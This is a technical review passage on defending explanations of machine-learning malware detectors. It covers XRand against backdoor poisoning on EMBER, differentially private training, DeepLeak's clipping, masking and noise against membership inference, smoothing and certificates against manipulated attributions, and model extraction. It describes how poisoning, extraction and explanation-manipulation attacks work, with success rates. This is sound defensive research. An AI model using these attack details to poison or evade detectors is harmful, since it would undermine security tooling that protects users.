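Nguyen and colleagues tested two detectors on EMBER, with 1% of the training files poisoned. They measured attack success as the share of pattern-carrying malware that the poisoned detector called harmless, counting only malware that a clean detector had caught. For LightGBM (the tree model behind EMBER's baseline), success fell from 77.8% with ordinary SHAP explanations to 10.2% with XRand at ε = 1. With XRand at ε = 10, success was 5.3% for a neural network called EmberNN. At the same ε, it was 9.6% on a smaller collection of PDF files and 7% on a smaller collection of Android apps.

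These reductions are large, and the test used real malware data, unlike most tests in this area. But the paper doesn't report how well the same attacker would do with verdicts alone, so the results don't show how much of the attack's success came from explanations. The attacker also trusted XRand's ranking, while an adaptive attacker would know that the real top ten are still among the first 60. XRand also doesn't stop anyone from deriving explanations from the verdicts. Oksuz and colleagues point out that XRand's published evaluation covers only the backdoor attack, so its effect on extraction, membership inference and inversion is unknown.

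Nguyen and colleagues also report that XRand's explanations remain faithful, but their test could easily miss the damage. They erased the top 20% of features according to each explanation and measured the change in log-odds. For EMBER, that is about 470 features, and XRand moves features within the first 60 places of the overall ranking. If both features in a swap are among the 470, the test erases both with or without the swap, and the result is the same. This won't hold for every file, because a file's own ranking can differ from the overall one. Erasing only the top 5 or 10 features would be a much better test, especially for a product that shows a short list.

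The swaps affect only features that point to harmless software, so an analyst looking at a flagged file still sees accurate evidence that it is malicious. A malware author who wants to know what triggered the alarm sees the same evidence, so XRand offers little protection against evasion. The distortion is greatest in explanations of why a file seems safe. Wrong reasons are risky there, because analysts in Bono's trial were most prone to accept the AI's mistakes when it had cleared an email. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test XRand with analysts.

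### What the robustness bounds assume

The XRand paper adds two certificates, which are proofs that a stated class of input changes cannot change an output by more than a stated amount. Neither applies directly to an ordinary detector that uses XRand.

The bound for training time is about how many poisoned files it takes to change a verdict. It assumes a bagged ensemble, in which many models each train on a random sample of the data and then vote. If the correct label leads the other by a share g of the votes, and each model trains on s of the N files, the ensemble can withstand roughly

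$$N\left(\sqrt[s]{1 + g} - 1\right)$$

added files. Suppose, for example, that N is 600,000, s is 1,000 and the correct label wins by 90% to 10%. The result is about 353 files, while the attack on EMBER used about 6,000.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate this number for the service's own data and again after adding files from users. They interpret the difference as a bound on the number of poisoned files among the additions, so values of 500 and 380 would give a bound of 120. This interpretation requires that nobody has tampered with the service's own data. It also isn't clear that the difference measures poisoning, since a batch of harmless but unusual files could make the votes closer too.

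The time-of-use bound is on how strong a trigger the detector can withstand. It requires adding noise to the detector's input in an amount that depends on how much XRand changed the explanations. The paper averages that change over all files and features, but differential privacy needs the worst case. If XRand changes two of a file's 2,351 attributions by 0.25 each, the average change is 0.0002. Noise scaled to that average provides no guarantee for those two features. The paper reports certified accuracy of about 90% at ε of 1 or less, but that figure is reliable only if the average can stand in for the worst case.

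### Training the detector privately

The maker can also add the noise during training. The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits how much each example can affect an update to the model's weights and then adds noise to the update. The finished model has a central differential privacy guarantee for every training file.

Patel and colleagues explain why this protects explanations too. Differential privacy survives post-processing, so calculations on a private output can't weaken its guarantee unless they use the protected data again. The maker can therefore release any number of gradients or SHAP values computed from a private model without using more of the training privacy budget. If the explanation method goes back to the training files, for example to fill in unknown features, the maker needs a separate guarantee for those files.

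Adding noise only to the explanations is a poor substitute for training the model privately. Patel and colleagues prove that their explanation method gives the training data some protection even when the training wasn't private, but the privacy budget grows in proportion to the number of stored records, and a larger budget means weaker protection. With 100,000 records and ε = 0.01 per explanation, the budget would be on the order of 1,000.

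Private training often makes the model less accurate. Patel and colleagues trained neural networks on film reviews and on photographs of faces.

| Training budget | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 52% | 51% |
| ε = 2 | 74% | 62% |
| ε = 10 | 81% | 80% |
| No privacy | 83.6% | 84.3% |

At ε = 0.5 the models were hardly better than guessing, and in the face example the explanation scattered importance at random over the image. The explanation may well have been faithful, since the model itself was bad. Patel and colleagues also found that models with stronger privacy were harder to explain, so their method needed a larger explanation budget to reach the same quality.

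Fine-tuning a pretrained model can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy noise. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) took image models pretrained on a large general collection and fine-tuned them on five smaller datasets. Without differential privacy, the models' explanations leaked a lot about which images had been used in training. On food photographs, one attack identified about 20% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. With private fine-tuning at ε between 0.5 and 8, the attacks did little or no better than guessing, though slight success remained on one dataset at the weaker privacy settings.

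Huang and colleagues report that the models stayed accurate, but they didn't examine the quality of the explanations. The guarantee also covers only the images used for fine-tuning. Oksuz and colleagues cite a less favorable study, in which practical settings for private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the predictions and the explanations. A maker of malware detectors can hope for results like Huang's only if it can start from a good model whose training data doesn't need protection.

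Tree models such as EMBER's baseline need a different method, because DP-SGD works on models that learn through gradients. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) added differential privacy to tree models that several parties train together. The noise significantly changed the order of the most important features and spread importance over all of them. SHAP values for individual features changed less, though the top features still shifted.

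A study of counterfactuals (similar inputs with a different verdict) is more discouraging. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on brain-wave readings and on Wi-Fi signals that indicate which building a person is in. Private training reduced accuracy on the brain-wave data from 96% to 82% at ε = 1 and to 90% at ε = 10. On the Wi-Fi data, accuracy fell from 100% to 40% at ε = 1 and to 86% at ε = 10. Losses this large would hardly be acceptable in a scanner that must flag under 0.1% of harmless files.

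The counterfactuals changed little. They stayed about as close to the original inputs as before on the brain-wave data, but were generally farther away on the Wi-Fi data. These measures don't assess whether the model's verdict is right, and even a close counterfactual can mislead the analyst if the verdict is wrong.

Releasing counterfactuals also seemed to undo much of the protection. At ε = 3 on the brain-wave data, a membership attack was 27% accurate without counterfactuals and 79% accurate with them. The size of this jump is hard to interpret because 27% accuracy isn't proof of good protection. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 73% of the time. The study's other measure, the share of training records that the attack failed to identify, also showed weaker protection. In one version of the defense at ε = 10, it fell from 56% to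 9% when the attacker could use counterfactuals.

These results are consistent with the post-processing argument. The tool that generated the counterfactuals used the original training data, so the model's privacy guarantee didn't cover the counterfactuals. A maker who trains a model with differential privacy should make sure that the explanation software can't read the training files.

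## Clipping, masking and tuned noise without a formal guarantee

The noise that differential privacy requires often makes the attributions for a single file unreadable. A maker can instead add just enough noise to stop the attacks it knows about. The explanation stays more readable, but there is no proven limit on what a new attack could achieve, so how far the protection can be trusted depends on how well it was tested. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 15 explanation methods to stop membership inference.

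### Three changes to an attribution vector

The procedure starts with clipping, which moves any attribution outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A model can give unusually large attributions to examples it has memorized, and clipping hides them. Masking then sets weak attributions to zero, because tiny but consistent differences can also give training examples away. Finally, Gaussian noise blurs the differences that remain. For an attribution φᵢ, the released value is

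$$\tilde\phi_i = m_\tau\bigl(\min(\max(\phi_i, c_{\min}),\, c_{\max})\bigr) + z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

c_min and c_max are the ends of the clipping range, m_τ sets values with magnitude below τ to zero, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table applies these steps to a made-up detector with six features, using c_min = −0.25, c_max = 0.25, τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.03.

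| Feature | Original | After clipping | After masking | Noise | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section entropy | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| Imports for writing into another process | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.03 | +0.25 |
| Web addresses among the strings | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Compile date | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| File size | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
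| Valid digital signature | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 | +0.02 | −0.16 |

Entropy started with almost twice the attribution of the imports, but now the imports come first. Clipping reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.03, and noise of this size reverses a gap of 0.03 about 24% of the time. Without clipping, the noise would almost never have changed the order. The compile date's +0.04 is entirely noise, since masking had already removed the real value. The released numbers also add up to 0.43 instead of 0.54, so they no longer account for the file's score.

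The published algorithm sets every attribution below the threshold to zero. Taken literally, this would remove the signature's −0.18, the analyst's only strong evidence that the file is harmless. Ben Hmida and colleagues probably meant to compare absolute values, as in the table, since they describe masking as removing weak values and their clipping range has a separate limit for negative ones. A maker that copies the algorithm should still check this line.

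Adding noise after masking causes another problem for detectors with thousands of features. Suppose masking leaves only five of EMBER's 2,351 features. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would push about six of the zeroed features beyond ±0.09, so a top-5 list could easily include features that had nothing to do with the verdict. Masking after adding noise helps only if the threshold is well above the noise. With a threshold of 0.05, more than 200 features containing only noise would remain. A threshold of 0.12 would usually remove them all, but it would also remove the web addresses.

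### Choosing settings by running the attack

DeepLeak finds the amount of noise by trial and error, whereas differential privacy calculates it from a worst case. In each trial, the software picks values for the range, the threshold and the noise and applies them to the explanations. It then runs a membership attack on the explanations and measures how useful they still are. The first few trials show which way to move each setting, and later ones concentrate on promising values. After about 20 trials, the maker chooses settings that combine low leakage with high usefulness. Ben Hmida and colleagues state that this gives no formal guarantee.

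The search applied clipping, masking and noise to only five of the 15 methods. The other ten, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, already have settings, so the search adjusted those instead. For SHAP, it changed the number and shape of the segments that the software divides a picture into. Fewer segments give a coarser explanation, much like adding up attributions over EMBER's feature groups. Good results for SHAP therefore don't show that noise protects SHAP values.

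### How much leakage remained

Ben Hmida and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and on GTSRB, which contains traffic signs. The attacker trains a similar model, called a shadow model, so he knows which images it learned from. He computes the shadow model's explanations for those images and for others, and trains a second model to tell the two groups of explanations apart. He then applies this second model to the target's explanations, without using the target's predictions.

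The table shows the percentage of training images that the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other images, before and after hardening. Random guessing would identify 0.1%. Anchors, in the last row, explains a prediction with a rule that lists a small set of features that are enough to keep the prediction the same.

| Method | What the search adjusted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
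|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Clipping, masking, noise | 5.24 → 0.06 | 18.84 → 0.00 | 5.84 → 0.00 |
| DeepLIFT | Clipping, masking, noise | 1.00 → 0.00 | 11.82 → 0.00 | 37.61 → 0.19 |
| SHAP | Image segments | 5.04 → 0.00 | 11.80 → 0.06 | 28.83 → 0.29 |
| LIME | Image segments | 10.26 → 0.12 | 10.26 → 1.07 | 21.52 → 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | How it adds up gradients | 4.88 → 0.34 | 16.42 → 4.02 | 43.52 → 15.88 |
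| Anchors | How it searches for rules | 45.44 → 14.16 | 43.32 → 20.02 | 80.80 → 0.00 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues summarize their results as a 46.5% to 95% reduction in leakage, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3%. Their individual figures imply slightly larger reductions, from 54% to 100%. Utility fell in eight of the 45 combinations of method and dataset, and the 3.3% is the average over those eight. The largest loss was 8.4%.

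Leakage can still be high after a large reduction. Anchors exposed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images even after tuning. Integrated Gradients exposed 16% of the traffic signs, partly because Ben Hmida and colleagues chose settings for it that favored utility over privacy.

They also compared hardening with differentially private training at weak budgets (ε between 8 and 10). Neither was better for every method. With SHAP on traffic signs, leakage was 0.29% after hardening and 8.23% after private training. With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-100, it was 4.02% after hardening and 0.68% after private training. But private training reduced the model's accuracy by 2.5% to 10%, while hardening leaves the model unchanged.

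### A stable explanation can be useless

DeepLeak's measure of utility is sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation E when the input changes by at most a small amount r:

$$S(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|E(x + \delta) - E(x)\|$$

Ben Hmida and colleagues count lower sensitivity as higher utility, so a product that showed the same vector for every file would get a perfect score. They also tried a fidelity measure but dropped it because its values were on very different scales for different methods. The 3.3% is therefore a loss of stability and does not measure whether the explanation still matches the model or helps anyone.

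Adding noise also seems to improve the score on this measure. On the traffic signs, masking alone raised the sensitivity of plain gradients by 114%, while noise alone lowered it by 88%. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the drop to noise drowning out the effect of small input changes, but noise can't cause such a drop under the formula above. If the product draws new noise each time, the two explanations tend to differ more, and if it reuses the same noise, the noise cancels out. The software may have divided the change by the size of the explanation, which noise increases, and this would lower the result without making the explanation any better for the reader.

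The same test gives little reason to prefer all three steps to noise alone. Noise alone cut leakage from 5.48% to 0.13% for plain gradients and from 6.64% to 0 for deconvolution, a related method. All three steps together cut it to 0 for plain gradients and 0.13% for deconvolution. Most of the traffic-sign subsets held 1,500 images, so 0.13% is about two images. Differences that small can't show which order of steps is best, or whether a maker needs clipping and masking.

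### Did the attack detect membership?

When the shadow model's training images and the comparison images came from the same distribution, the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of the training images, which is close to guessing. The attack improved sharply when Ben Hmida and colleagues then took the comparison images from a different distribution. For SmoothGrad, the share of training images identified rose from 0.07% to 10.38%.

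This change makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a malware team compares explanations for its training files from 2024 with explanations for new files from 2026. An attack might separate the two groups because malware changed, even if the detector had memorized nothing. *DeepLeak* doesn't make clear whether the comparison images in the final scoring also came from a different distribution. If they did, the attack may have been partly detecting where the images came from.

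Two other results fit this suspicion, though they don't prove it. Ben Hmida and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-100 model, raising its accuracy on new images from 45% to 80%. The attack hardly weakened for six of the seven methods, although a model that generalizes better should usually reveal less about its training images. With Anchors on CIFAR-100, the attack's success rose from 43% to 62% under private training, which should have reduced membership leakage.

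The main test also favored the attacker, who trained his shadow model on 10,000 images from the target's own training set. When he used separate images, his success on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.26% to 4.6% for LIME but stayed at about 5% for SHAP. A maker shouldn't assume that an attacker needs any of the real training files.

The choice of settings also favors the defense. The search kept the settings that worked best against one attack, and the reported results come from testing them against that same attack. Another attack could do better, especially if the attacker retrains it on hardened explanations. Switching to one alternative shadow model design made the attack on the original explanations fail completely for three methods and improve for three others.

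### Noise that hides personal attributes

Noise may also protect the person or file that an explanation describes. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tests this against attribute inference, in which an attacker uses someone's explanation to infer a fact such as their sex or race. The explanations came from applying Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME to neural networks trained on income, credit, criminal-justice and hospital records. The paper compares three defenses over 352 attacks: training on synthetic data (artificial records with similar statistics to the real ones), differentially private training, and adding noise to the finished explanations.

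| Defense | Share of attacks it weakened | Largest drop in attack success | Largest rise in attack success | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 48% | 9% | 27% | −12 to +3 points |
| Private training | 44% | 37% | 18% | −37 to −6 points |
| Noise on explanations | 93% | 49% | Under 4% | None |

The largest reduction was 49.47%, for Integrated Gradients on the income data. A drop of that size means an attack that was almost always right is now right only about half the time. Noise helped much less where the attack was already weak, as on the credit data. The other two defenses were unreliable, probably because they protect training records and not the person the explanation is about.

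Noise chosen without a privacy calculation worked about as well as noise calibrated for ε = 1. This supports tuning noise by experiment, but the researchers picked the scale of the uncalibrated noise at random, so the study doesn't give makers a setting to copy.

The test may overstate how well the noise works. On three of the four datasets, the number of noisy explanations equals half the size of the attacker's data, so the attacker may have trained on clean explanations and seen noisy ones only in the final test. The researchers suggest that the noise worked by misleading the attacker's classifier, and a classifier trained on noisy explanations might be harder to mislead.

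They also report that the explanations stayed about as faithful as before on most of their measures. It is hard to see how noise could hide a person's sex or race almost completely and leave the rest of the explanation intact, so the measures may have been too insensitive to detect the damage. A maker can check this by scoring random numbers as if they were an explanation. If the random numbers do about as well as the real attributions, the measure can't show that noise is harmless.

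### Little effect on model extraction

Noise appears to be a much weaker defense when the attacker wants to copy the model. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023) presents an attack that needs no collected data, because the attacker uses a generator to invent inputs and trains a copy to match the target's predictions and explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that perturbing the explanations changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. The perturbation followed a standard technique for fooling image classifiers, which shifts each value slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

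The copy could still learn from the predictions, which the defense did not change. Explanations for many inputs can also reveal more about the model than any single one. A linear detector, for example, has the same gradient for every file. If the maker adds independent random noise to each gradient, an attacker can average the noise away over many different files, so noise that hides a fact about one file may do little to protect the detector.

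These two figures don't show how much of the leakage from explanations remained. The defense removed 0.65 points, which would be most of the leakage if explanations had added one point, but very little of it if they had added 9.25 points, as they did on CIFAR-10 in the extraction attack from the first section. Measuring how much they added here would require a baseline attack that uses only predictions.

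Changing how the product generates explanations may work better than perturbing them afterward. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that built differential privacy into a counterfactual generator. This brought the attacker's copy closer to what he could achieve without counterfactuals, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness. The study covers only counterfactual explanations.

### What to retest on a malware scanner

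The evidence suggests that tuned noise can hide training membership and simple personal attributes from the attacks tested in these studies. It doesn't show that noise prevents anyone from copying a detector. Neither DeepLeak nor the comparison of privacy technologies tested evasion or the attacks that reconstruct the feature values of a submitted file.

Adding noise to only the scores or only the explanations leaves the other unprotected. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test of MemGuard, a defense that perturbs a model's confidence scores to prevent membership inference. Attackers who used the unaltered explanations could still rank a training record above one outside the training set about 87% to 89% of the time. A scanner that releases both scores and explanations therefore needs testing against an attacker who uses both.

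The maker of a tree-based detector can't reuse DeepLeak's settings for SHAP, because TreeSHAP doesn't use image segments. The maker would have to clip, mask or add noise to the SHAP values, which DeepLeak didn't test. It should try noise alone first, since clipping and masking may damage the explanation without adding protection.

For the membership test, the maker should take training files and comparison files from the same sources and the same weeks. It should keep related builds of one program in the same group, so that the attack can't succeed by recognizing the program. The maker also needs many comparison files, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1,500 files allow only one false alarm, while 100,000 allow 100. Identifying even 1% of EMBER's 600,000 labeled training files would expose 6,000 of them.

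The maker should tune the settings on one set of files and report the results on another, using several shadow models and at least one attack not used in the tuning. If the product draws new noise for every request, the test should let the attacker average the answers to repeated requests.

The maker can measure usefulness by counting how many of the original top five features remain and how often a feature's sign changes, and by checking the descriptive accuracy of the new list. If these results look acceptable, it can repeat its analyst trial with the hardened explanations.

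The maker has to repeat all of this when the detector changes, because the old settings may not suit the new attributions. In DeepLeak's tests, 20 tuning runs took between 20 minutes and 28 hours, depending on the explanation method. A maker that updates its detector every week may have to choose a faster explanation method or accept weaker evidence that the noise still works.

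## Smoothing attributions against manipulated inputs

The noise described in the last two sections limits leakage, and the maker adds most of it to the explanation or the model. Adding noise to the input can also make manipulation harder. In this method, called smoothing, the product makes many slightly altered copies of a file's features, computes attributions for each copy and reports the average. Smoothing is meant to ensure that an attacker who changes a file slightly can change its explanation only slightly.

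### Why a tiny change can replace an explanation

The two-signal detector from the first section scores a file by the smaller of its packing and injection signals. Here are two nearly identical files.

| File | Packing | Injection | Score | Gradient attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | Packing 1, injection 0 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Packing 0, injection 1 |

The two files have equal scores, but one explanation lists only packing and the other only injection. This happens because the score has a sharp bend where the two signals are equal, and the files lie on opposite sides of it. Integrated Gradients flips in the same way because it gives all the credit to the smaller signal. SHAP gives each signal 0.5 in both files, so this particular bend doesn't affect it.

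Many neural networks consist of flat pieces joined at such bends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins, while the score hardly moves. An attacker can search for a useful jump. Warnecke and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_{\delta}\; d_e\bigl(g(x+\delta),\, e_t\bigr) + \gamma\, d_p\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\bigr)$$

The attacker wants an input change δ that moves the explanation g close to a chosen target e_t while keeping the detector's output f unchanged. The two d's measure how far the explanation is from the target and how far the output is from its original value, and γ sets the weight of the second distance.

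This search needs the model's parameters, but an attacker may be able to use a copy of the model instead. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of two detectors using the detectors' predictions. On average, the copy's explanations shared about seven of the top ten features with the original's for Android apps, and five or six for PDF files. A manipulation prepared on a copy could therefore fail on the real product, but the maker can't count on it failing every time.

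### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the simplest version. It adds Gaussian noise η to the input and averages the gradients:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\eta)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

With σ = 0.2, packing is the smaller signal in 51.4% of file A's copies, so the attributions become 0.51 for packing and 0.49 for injection. File B gets 0.49 and 0.51. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Between the two files' attributions, it rises from 0 to 0.998. The smoothed explanation is also arguably better, since both signals matter near the bend.

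But the product can only average a limited number of copies. With 300, each of these attributions has a standard error of about 0.03, so packing and injection could swap places whenever an analyst reopens the alert. The maker can prevent this by generating the noise from a secret key and the file's features, as with differential privacy. Smoothing removes the jumps in the numbers but leaves the sharp cutoff of a top-5 list.

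A few copies with extreme attributions can distort an average. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) estimates the median instead. Each copy's attribution is equally likely to fall above or below the true median, so with ten copies there is only a 0.2% chance that all ten fall on the same side. The range from the lowest to the highest value is therefore a 99.8% confidence interval for the median. The paper reports that its method helps even against adaptive attackers, but the confidence interval doesn't prove this. It shows how accurately the copies estimate the median for one file, and an attacker who changes the file can move the median itself.

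Smoothing helped little, if at all, when Wang and Kong (2024) attacked explanations of small color photographs in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*. They measured the share of top features that remained at the top after the attack. For an ordinary network explained with Integrated Gradients, smoothing raised this share from 47% to 53%. For a network whose training penalized unstable attributions, it raised the share from 84% to 85%, and on two other specially trained networks it made the results slightly worse. Changing the training, which the next section covers, helped far more than smoothing did.

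### A theorem that fails as printed

Wang and Kong also offer a certificate. They draw the copies uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input, and measure an attacker's change by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their theorem says that for every changed input x̃ within a distance ε of x,

$$\cos\bigl(h(x), h(\tilde x)\bigr) \ge \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + M^2\,V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

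Here M is the largest possible size of an unsmoothed attribution vector, V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls around x and x̃. When the balls overlap more, the two averages share more copies and the bound rises.

For ε = 0.5, the reported bounds on handwritten digits run from 0.30 to 0.51 for an ordinary network and reach 0.64 for one whose attributions were made more stable. On ImageNet photographs, the range is 0.26 to 0.30. These bounds are weak even if they hold, since a cosine of 0.30 allows an angle of 73 degrees. Each bound takes 100,000 copies by default. Wang and Kong report about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. With 100,000 copies, that would require more than 6,000 attributions a second, so the timing probably comes from a smaller sample.

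The theorem is false as printed, and a counterexample needs only one feature. Suppose a detector's score rises with slope 1 as the feature goes from −1 to −0.5, stays flat until 1, and then falls with slope 1 until 1.5. Let r = 1. For an input of 0, the copies lie between −1 and 1, and a quarter of them land on the rising part, so the smoothed gradient is +0.25. For an input of 0.5, the copies lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and a quarter land on the falling part, so the smoothed gradient is −0.25. The score is the same at both inputs, but the cosine between their attributions is −1, below the theorem's lower bound of 0.447.

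The proof treats a change at right angles to the original attribution as the worst case, but a change that partly opposes it is worse. Write A for M·V_U/V_S, the most that the smoothed attribution can move. The same argument then gives

$$\cos\bigl(h(x), h(\tilde x)\bigr) \ge \sqrt{1 - \frac{A^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}} \quad\text{if } A < \|h(x)\|,$$

and no guarantee otherwise. That condition holds only where the printed bound exceeds 0.707, and none of the bounds above do. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images for each setting without breaking a bound. This is useful evidence about one attack, but it can't replace the missing proof.

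The corrected version also shows why the method is hard to use with many features. The method gives a guarantee only if the two balls overlap by more than half, and for a given r and ε, the overlap shrinks as the number of features grows. With EMBER's 2,351 features, r would have to be at least 36 times ε. The product would then average over copies that differ from the file about 36 times as much as the attacker's version does.

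### Certifying one feature at a time

A more modest certificate is easier to prove. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, ask whether a given pixel stays among the top K% of attributions. They compute attributions for noisy copies of an image and mark each pixel as in or out of the top K% for each copy. If a pixel gets the same mark with probability above a threshold τ, then no change smaller than

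$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can alter the smoothed mark. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. With their settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10.

Suppose a malware scanner did the same for its top-5 list with 100 copies. A count of 76 wouldn't be enough, because 100 copies give only an estimate of the probability. To certify a single feature with 99.9% confidence, the scanner has to find it in the top five in at least 89 copies. If the scanner checks all 2,351 features at once, the simplest correction for multiple tests raises that minimum to 95. If section entropy then makes the top five in 97 copies, the suspicious imports in 96 and the missing signature in 91, the scanner can certify the first two lines but has to mark the third as uncertain. It makes sense to show this to analysts, so they know which lines a small change couldn't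 have put there.

But a radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change one color value by a tenth of its range, or all 150,528 values in the image by 0.00026 each.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. When they explained individual input pixels, they could certify almost none of the pixels for plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They could certify many more for LRP and for RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect. For every method, coarser maps from a late layer of the network were easier to certify. But plain gradients at that layer produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. Nearly all of that pattern could be certified, even though it located the right object no better than chance.

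### Files don't change by small distances

Both certificates limit a Euclidean distance, which suits photographs but poorly describes what a malware author does. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no feature can't change by less than 1. Adding a digital signature therefore changes the input by at least ten times the certified radius of 0.10. To cover that one change with τ = 0.75, the scanner would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.48 to a feature that is always 0 or 1. Raising τ to 0.99 cuts the standard deviation to 0.43, but then at least 688 copies must all agree.

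For a detector that reads raw bytes, inserting one byte is enough to break the guarantee. An insertion near the start of a one-megabyte file shifts every later byte by one place. If the content looks random and bytes are scaled from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the original and modified files is about 408, although the program may work exactly as before.

Smoothing also relies on noisy copies that may not resemble real programs. A copy might have 2.4 sections, -3 exported functions and a signature that is 60% present. No program has such features, so the detector never learned to score them, and its average behavior on these copies may have little to do with its behavior on real files. One variant of SHAP has the same weakness. Adding noise to the raw bytes instead would mostly produce programs that don't run.

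Gradient smoothing also doesn't work on EMBER's tree model, so the maker would have to average TreeSHAP values instead. Anani and colleagues' certificate would still apply, since it works with any attribution method, but it would still hold only within a tiny radius.

Some newer certificates use the number of changed features instead of a distance. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep only the features that an explanation selects, add a few others at random and check whether the verdict stays the same. If 59 random additions in a row leave the verdict unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all such additions would change it.

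An attacker doesn't choose at random, though. There are about 2.15 billion ways to add up to three of EMBER's features to a top-5 list, so the certificate could hold even if more than 100 million of those additions change the verdict. The certificate also concerns only whether the listed features are enough to support the verdict, so it doesn't limit how far the list can change when the file does.

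Jin and colleagues compare their method with an older one that does cover the worst case. The older method averages the detector's output over copies of the input with randomly deleted features, but it protects against very few added features. If each feature is kept with probability 0.25, the method can certify protection against at most two additions, and the smoothed classifier is noticeably less accurate.

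*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) is closer to what a security product needs. It explains an ensemble in which each vote depends on a random group of features. An attacker who can modify up to T features must change the votes of many groups to change the verdict, which makes the modified features important in the explanation. *EnsembleSHAP* proves a minimum number of modified features that must appear among the e most important ones. An analyst examining a file that evaded the detector would therefore see some of what the attacker changed.

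This guarantee applies when the attacker changes the verdict, so it doesn't cover the flagged file from the first section, whose verdict stays "malicious" while the reasons given for it come to look harmless. T would also have to be large for EMBER, because adding one import can change the hashed import slots, the file size and many of the byte counts at once.

A maker can instead average the attributions over more realistic copies of the file. To make each copy, the product could pad the file, add an unused import or alter the compile date, then check that the copy still runs. None of the theorems above covers this average, so the maker would have to test it against an attacker who makes the same kinds of edit.

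### Certificates for the verdict

Researchers have made more progress on certifying malware verdicts. One approach is de-randomized smoothing, which has a malware version called DRSM. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector of this type that splits a file into chunks, classifies each separately and takes a vote. The method uses no random noise, so the certificate is exact.

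If a file of one million bytes is split into 20 chunks of 50,000, and 15 chunks are classified as malicious and five as harmless, the majority verdict is malicious. An attacker who overwrites 150,000 consecutive bytes changes at most four chunks. Even if all four switch from malicious to harmless, the majority is still malicious, by 11 to 9. The paper also derives certificates for insertions, including padding. *RS-Del* (2023) measures changes by edit distance, which suits insertions much better than Euclidean distance does, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) seeks guarantees against evasion. All three certify the verdict but don't protect the explanation.

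In the example, the four chunks might be the ones that contain the injection code. The verdict would not change, but an explanation that listed the suspicious chunks would no longer point to that code. Each vote depends only on its own chunk, so the design already guarantees that overwriting four chunks changes at most four lines of a 20-line list of votes, although the attacker can choose which four.

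A classifier's verdict can stay the same while the reasons for it change seriously. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker planted a rare cue in the Telegram messages that a classifier learned from. The attack succeeded up to 88% of the time, yet accuracy on validation data improved, and the sets of plausible labels that the system offered kept their intended 90% coverage. A measure of explanation stability did track the attack's success, with a correlation of 0.79. The test used poisoned text rather than a doctored file, and a correlation can't prove anything about a single message, but the result is a good reason to monitor explanations as well as verdicts.

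### Stability on security detectors

Most published stability figures for security detectors don't measure resistance to manipulation. In repeated runs by Warnecke and colleagues, gradients and Integrated Gradients were perfectly stable, yet both flip between files A and B. The methods that rely on random sampling did worst on a detector that reads the instructions of Android apps. Only 4% of the top 50 features overlapped between runs for LIME, and under 1% for SHAP, so an attacker would hardly need to manipulate these explanations.

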